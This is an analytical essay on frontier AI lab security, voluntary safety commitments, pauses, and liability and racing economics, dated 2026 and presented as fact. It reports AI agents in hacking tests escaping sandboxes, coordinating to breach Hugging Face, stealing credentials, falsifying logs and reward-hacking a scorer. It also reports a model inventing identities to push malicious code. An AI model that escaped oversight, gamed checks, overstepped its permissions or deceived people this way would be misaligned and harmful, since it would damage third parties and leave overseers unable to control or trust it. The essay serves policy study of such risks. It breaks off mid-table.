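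An attacker can also get much of a model's value without stealing the weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Access controls on the weights don't prevent this, though the copy may be imperfect. RAND's SL3 defences include limits on how many requests one account can make, along with automatic and manual monitoring for malicious queries. But an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts, and stricter limits will also catch some honest users, because a customer with a lot of work can look much like a distiller. The experts agreed that they were very uncertain about how feasible such attacks were and how well the defences worked.

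Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest account of how much these measures disrupt a lab's work. In early April, the company's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

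### The attack on Hugging Face

These defences are designed mostly for human attackers. In July 2026 the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which could do damage without any weights leaving the company.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Some safeguards were off because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

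There had been signs of trouble for two months, according to OpenAI's technical report:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to reply.
- By 26 May agents had used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
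- On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restricted the agents' access, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

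Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, which often divided up the work and passed it on.

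The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster. They also obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. They altered one repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

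Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra. The agents' activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the breach on 20 July. OpenAI made the connection public the next day and says that no customer data was affected.

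### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. On METR's account, they attacked another company to get around this check, which METR believes OpenAI had not implemented.

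Both explanations involve reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that earlier training had encouraged reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent broke into where the reference solution was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledge that the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigation did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the planned repairs, so it does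 not confirm that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The two accounts also differ on whether the records can be trusted. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both may be true if METR and OpenAI looked at different records. But monitoring depends on those logs, so agents that can falsify even a few of them are a serious concern. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause, work that could take weeks or months.

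### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model by 25 July and locked down its weights. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

OpenAI then rebuilt the environment where models are trained and tested. High-risk work now runs in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control, with no direct or indirect route to the live internet. OpenAI also removed the package service from this environment, which it had provided because some work needed outside software. It says its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The new environment is less convenient for work that needs outside software.

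OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to reinforcement learning and tests of frontier models. The monitoring had previously concentrated on coding agents inside the company. Staff now receive serious alerts at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but a monitoring tool did catch them on 27 June, and the staff on call let the test continue. The rule about pausing therefore seems at least as important as the extra monitoring. Staff will lose some research time, because some of the runs they stop will turn out to have been harmless.

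### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. It argued that Anthropic's answers gave no reason to think the company's own systems would ever have caught it. In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

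In Anthropic's three incidents, unlike OpenAI's, the models did not have to break out of anything. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. According to the letter, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic blames motivated reasoning and recklessness in its models as well as poor security. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

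It has since added a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and paused outside tests until its partners agreed to new rules. Partners must now check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They must also tell the model what it must not do, rather than what it can't do, so that if the model turns out to have internet access, it still has an instruction not to use it.

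Anthropic also tested whether bad training could produce this kind of behaviour by training a model on 80 real exercises that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding models for cheating contributes to such incidents, although Anthropic doesn't think it is the only cause.

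### Whether policy research saw this coming

RAND's scale has five classes of attacker, all of them people or organisations. An employee can count as an insider threat, but the scale doesn't cover a model that the lab itself is running. It is meant to prevent the theft of weights, so a lab could do well on it and still be unprepared for its own agents to attack another company.

Many of the same defences would have helped, however. RAND recommends restrictions on shared accounts at SL1, the lowest level, and OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the package service. At SL3, RAND tells labs to assume that attackers already have unexpected access and to maintain two independent layers of security, but Anthropic was relying largely on one layer. RAND lists training, research and internal deployment among the environments to protect but doesn't list testing separately, and the breaches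 at both companies happened during tests.

Other policy work did treat the model as a possible threat. Before July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework had thresholds for misalignment, and Anthropic was publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. This work identified the danger but did not show how close it was. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. However, that assessment covered the period up to 15 July, before the company had found its own breaches. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

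Anthropic began its security effort in April partly because its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. The company now says the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. The first of its three breaches happened during one of those tests, also in April.

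## How well labs have kept their voluntary commitments

Most of the labs' voluntary commitments are as hard for outsiders to check as their claims about security. The best-known are the eight that the White House obtained from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House created no penalties for breaking the commitments and no way to monitor compliance.

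### What companies could show for their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all sixteen signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only material the company had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point on a question if this material showed it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

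The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also reports 22.9%, but its individual company scores average 17%.) Eleven companies got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two out of three points, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

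A company could score zero and still have good security. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed description of their defences could help an attacker. Some also develop few models of their own, so the security commitment hardly applied to them. But for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

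High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. All sixteen got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

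The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would earn the same point as one that started because it had promised the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

The safety frameworks labs have published since then are more specific, but studies of them have a similar limit. For example, METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting development covers only what the labs had written. A lab can also avoid violating its framework by changing the framework first.

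### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times, and some revisions removed promises that had become inconvenient. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy had broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed "warning sign" tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

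Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of revisions on its website. Anthropic therefore seems to have followed the policy in force at the time, but someone who remembered the 2023 promise would have had to compare documents to learn that it no longer applied.

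More importantly, Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would now pause only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk was "material", according to Mentat, a personal website that summarises reporting by TIME. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Board oversight and the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons stayed in place.

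Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. The new conditions make sense if a rival is close behind, because the rival may build the same dangerous model a few weeks later whether or not Anthropic stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more broadly that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

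Critics doubt that it would. Mentat says the old promise was the part of the policy that could have forced Anthropic to stop, and notes that the company dropped it during record fundraising, not in response to a crisis. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong about safety, or why he would then act on it. The revised rule also lets Anthropic decide for itself whether it is ahead and whether the risk is material. If every lab adopted the rule, any lab that thought it was behind could continue.

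METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought this put Anthropic past the threshold in its policy for a doubled pace of progress.

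She may be right, but the numbers are inconclusive. METR estimated that the true rate was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. If AI caused only four fifths of the increase, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace at the time of the review. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in early November that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy.

Outsiders can't determine for themselves whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without that evidence the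 public has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

### The pauses of 2026

Labs slowed down several times in 2026, sometimes at a significant loss to themselves. The immediate reason was usually an accident or a worrying test result.

| Restraint | Trigger | Cost | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face attack and evidence of Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks of that training, and a delay to its largest planned run | Work towards the release of GPT-6 Astra | Astra's release date, but not the pause |
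| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, August | Its models' breaches of real systems | Several weeks of training in those environments | Other training and product launches | METR later saw when several training runs ended |
| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models, September | An agent's escape from network controls, after earlier incidents | Training, testing and use of those models with tools | The launch of two other models had gone ahead | OpenAI's own account |
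| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | A flagship release planned for October | Access to GPT-6 Astra | The model's absence from the market |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced 30 November | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | A disclosure to investors, but not the schedule |

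OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning for models that the company intended to deploy. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it went ahead with the large training run it had held back. These dates come from the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed Astra or its successors without knowing the original schedule. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI had kept to its pause.

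Anthropic's pause that month came after it found the breaches in its own records. According to its August account of its security work, it stopped using higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did not stop training new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models had completed their training runs in July, August to September, and September to October. This was consistent with Anthropic's announcement, but METR's access gave the public a better idea of how limited the pause was.

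The September pause at OpenAI was broader. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means the model runs commands or operates other software, as most agents do. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both explanations could be true, since the earlier escapes would have made another one more alarming.

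OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days after the agent's escape. It said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to decide when those safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a lab giving up something valuable. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI had still not released it by mid-November. Withholding a release is easier to verify than pausing training because customers can see that a product is not on sale, though they can't see whether staff are using the model inside the company.

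### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 12 September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic acted unilaterally only on the first proposal, by agreeing to admit outside evaluators. Any slowdown still depended on other companies and governments.

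On 30 November Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, when a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment of the model with its developers' intentions. If progress was unsatisfactory in January, the company would wait longer. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

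The delay also took up staff time. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. The company had also begun to train sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

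The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair for a company close to its rivals, but the delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company improving at twice its former pace would still make about 21 months' worth of its earlier progress in a year. In fact, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

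Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after finishing training on a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to let people study the new model before it helps build its successor. Safety and security work is exempt, but the exemption could be hard to apply, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions might make the model both safer and more useful. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait of all frontier developers.

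Nobody outside the company can easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, observes that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how the company used the model. An opinion article, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

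The best independent evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. The prospectus also undermines the impression that the delay was new on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

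The blog also emphasizes the releases that were not delayed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Its shares rose on the day of the November announcement, but this doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and an index provider was adding them to its indexes, which obliged some funds to buy.

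A longer delay came earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That claim, too, rests mostly on Anthropic's word about when the model was ready and how far ahead it was.

Embedded evaluators now work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they could eventually make such claims easier to check, though thezvi thinks the labs still limit what evaluators can see to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can see the training schedule could confirm a six-week delay fairly easily, but would need much deeper access to confirm that nobody used a new model for the wrong kind of research for 14 days.

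### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic put off its training run. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow down.

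The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) endorsed Amodei's September proposal within two days. The proposal was for companies to slow down together, and they had not agreed on any limits, so Google did not break a promise by releasing Neon. But a lab that stops alone can't count on its rivals to wait, even when they say they agree with it.

Anthropic did much the same, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 while OpenAI was holding back its new flagship. Each company may have had good reasons to think its model was safe enough, and a rival's problem with one model isn't necessarily a reason to delay another. But customers who wanted a more capable model that autumn could get one elsewhere, so the delay mostly hurt OpenAI.

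OpenAI answered Anthropic's November announcement within hours, with an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said OpenAI would rather not build one than lose control of it. They also asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. The essay gave no numerical limit or date and named nobody to enforce the commitment, so a lab could sign it without changing its plans for that month.

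Amodei's more hopeful theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that when a lab adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers start to ask for it elsewhere, and other companies copy it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators almost at once, which is some evidence for this. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of training, so larger sacrifices may not spread in the same way.

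### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

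Having an auditor is an improvement on 2023, when the White House had no way to check what companies did. Amodei considers it similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. But if the auditor's findings stay private, the public would still have to look for evidence in documents that companies chose to publish, as Wang and colleagues did. Signatories also face no legal penalty for ignoring an unfavourable audit.

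Wang and colleagues found that some signatories in 2023 had promised to protect model weights, though they produced few, and recommended that future commitments suit each company's role. The 2026 accord has fewer signatories, most of which train frontier models. But Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, signed the same accord as the labs that buy its chips.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's testers

Labs have also let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models before release, although no law requires it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model with strong abilities in biology and cybersecurity, without giving the institute access first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

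Anthropic has not fully explained the decision. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that the company declined to comment when the Financial Times asked about the institute, and that some British officials suspected a request from Washington.

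A likely explanation is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier.

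A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which would include Mythos 5.1. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Either the policy allowed exceptions, perhaps after a US review, or it was newer than the official suggested. Anthropic has not confirmed that a government request was the reason for its decision on Mythos 5.1.

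If the US government did make the request, the missed test is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid scrutiny, and stronger evidence that voluntary testing depends on more than a lab's goodwill. The government had already imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, so the company had reason to take the request seriously even if the request had no legal force. The British institute had no legal right to insist on access.

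Anthropic and the institute continued to cooperate. On 23 October they published separate reports on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the institute's earlier test. The model had invented identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute could study this behaviour because it had access to Mythos 5, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's launch.

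## Why a lab's own incentives can leave too much risk

Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without British testing because the decision rested only on its own judgment and perhaps a request from Washington. The case for regulation is that such judgments will sometimes go wrong, even at an honest and well-run company. Part of the harm from a disaster would fall on outsiders, and courts can't make a company pay more than it owns. Competitors also push one another to hurry, and some mistakes can't be undone.

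### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call harm that an activity imposes on outsiders a negative externality. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers negative externalities the core problem of frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that training and releasing these models creates risks, including catastrophic ones, that the developers don't bear.

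Suppose a lab can earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model early, but the early release adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, is $10 billion. But the lab can lose no more than its $200 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $1 billion. Because this is less than the $5 billion it would earn, the lab releases the model early, even though the expected harm is greater than the gain.

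Now suppose that the lab could halve the added risk by spending $3 billion on a safeguard.

| | Society | The lab |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the early release | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected saving from the safeguard | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $3 billion cost | $2 billion gain | $2.5 billion loss |

The safeguard is a good purchase for society and a bad one for the lab, so the lab doesn't buy it.

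Nobody knows how to measure a figure like the 0.5%, but the result doesn't depend on its exact value. With the other numbers unchanged, society gains from the safeguard if the early release adds more than a 0.3% chance of disaster, while the lab gains only if it adds more than 3%. Between those two figures, the lab's interests conflict with society's. Below 0.3%, the lab is right to save its money, because society wouldn't gain from the safeguard either.

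A more serious objection is that people outside the lab share the benefits too. Customers may gain far more from a model than they pay for it, and other people may gain from the medicines or software it helps to produce. If these outsiders would gain more than $5 billion from the early release, the release is good for society despite the risk, and a law that prevented it would do harm.

Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting a lab impose risks on other people is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps careless developers as much as careful ones. If the model is just as useful with the safeguard, society also gets the same spillover benefits either way and should still want the lab to spend the $3 billion. In practice, safeguards often make a model slower or less useful, as OpenAI expected with Astra, and the decision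 should account for that loss.

### What a court can't collect

The usual way to make companies take account of harm to others is to let the victims sue. If the lab in the example had to pay for all the damage it caused, its expected loss would equal society's, and it would want the safeguard even if no regulator required it.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is likely to be enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that a law journal published the following year, compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points:

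- whether the government or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether the victims might never sue
- how much each system costs to run

Labs know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. The next two points favour regulation, at least for the largest disasters, because a lab may not be able to pay for the harm and victims may struggle to show which model, if any, helped an attacker. The fourth point is less clear. Courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, which favours liability, but a case about a frontier model would be long and technical. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984)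 found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

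The size of the problem depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take care, because enough care removes its liability entirely rather than only making an accident less likely.

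In the invented example, the lab would buy the safeguard under strict liability only if it had at least $1.2 trillion in assets. Under negligence, $600 billion would be enough if courts accepted the safeguard as sufficient care. A lab with $200 billion wouldn't buy it under either rule. But Weil emphasises that negligence requires a company only to follow established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows which practices are good enough for the most capable models. Strict liability gives a lab a reason to look for better ones.

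Liability can still be useful against some catastrophes. SB 53's legal definition starts at $1 billion in damage, which a lab worth $200 billion could pay. But Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the lab in the example had to insure against the whole $2 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion, or $5 billion with the safeguard. The lab would save $5 billion on its premium by spending $3 billion on the safeguard. But even then, it would be paying $8 billion to earn $5 billion, so it would cancel the early release. Weil proposes that the required cover increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a lab couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer or its own investors to cover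 the risk.

Shavell found that insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and adjust the price. If it can't, a fully insured company has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which at least risks losing its own assets. An insurer could confirm that a lab had bought security equipment, but would find it harder to tell whether the staff on call take alerts seriously. Insurers also have limited assets, and no ordinary policy would pay out $2 trillion.

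Weil's other remedy deals with harms that no one could pay for. He would let courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the risk it took while it still exists and has money. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also decides that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, and each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

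The attack on Hugging Face seems close to what Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but revealed a failure that could have been much worse. A jury would have had to estimate how much worse, though. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but points out that a regulator has to make the same estimate before anything has failed. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards far larger than the harm, though state courts or legislatures could change those rules.

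The most troubling weakness is that some catastrophes may come without a near miss, leaving nobody to sue until it is too late. Labs might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risks. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a defender of this kind of liability concedes the danger and says he would base punitive damages on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one.

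Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with other measures to cover several risks that are hard to address with lawsuits. A lab may be unable to keep out a hostile government's hackers, however much it expects to pay in damages. If a company publishes a model's weights and this helps a foreign rival catch up, competitive pressure may lead a third company to cut corners, and no court would hold the first company responsible for any harm that results.

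### How racing lowers safety

That last example depends on competition, which can lead a lab to take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

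A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so each extra team weakens every team's incentive to be safe.

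The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
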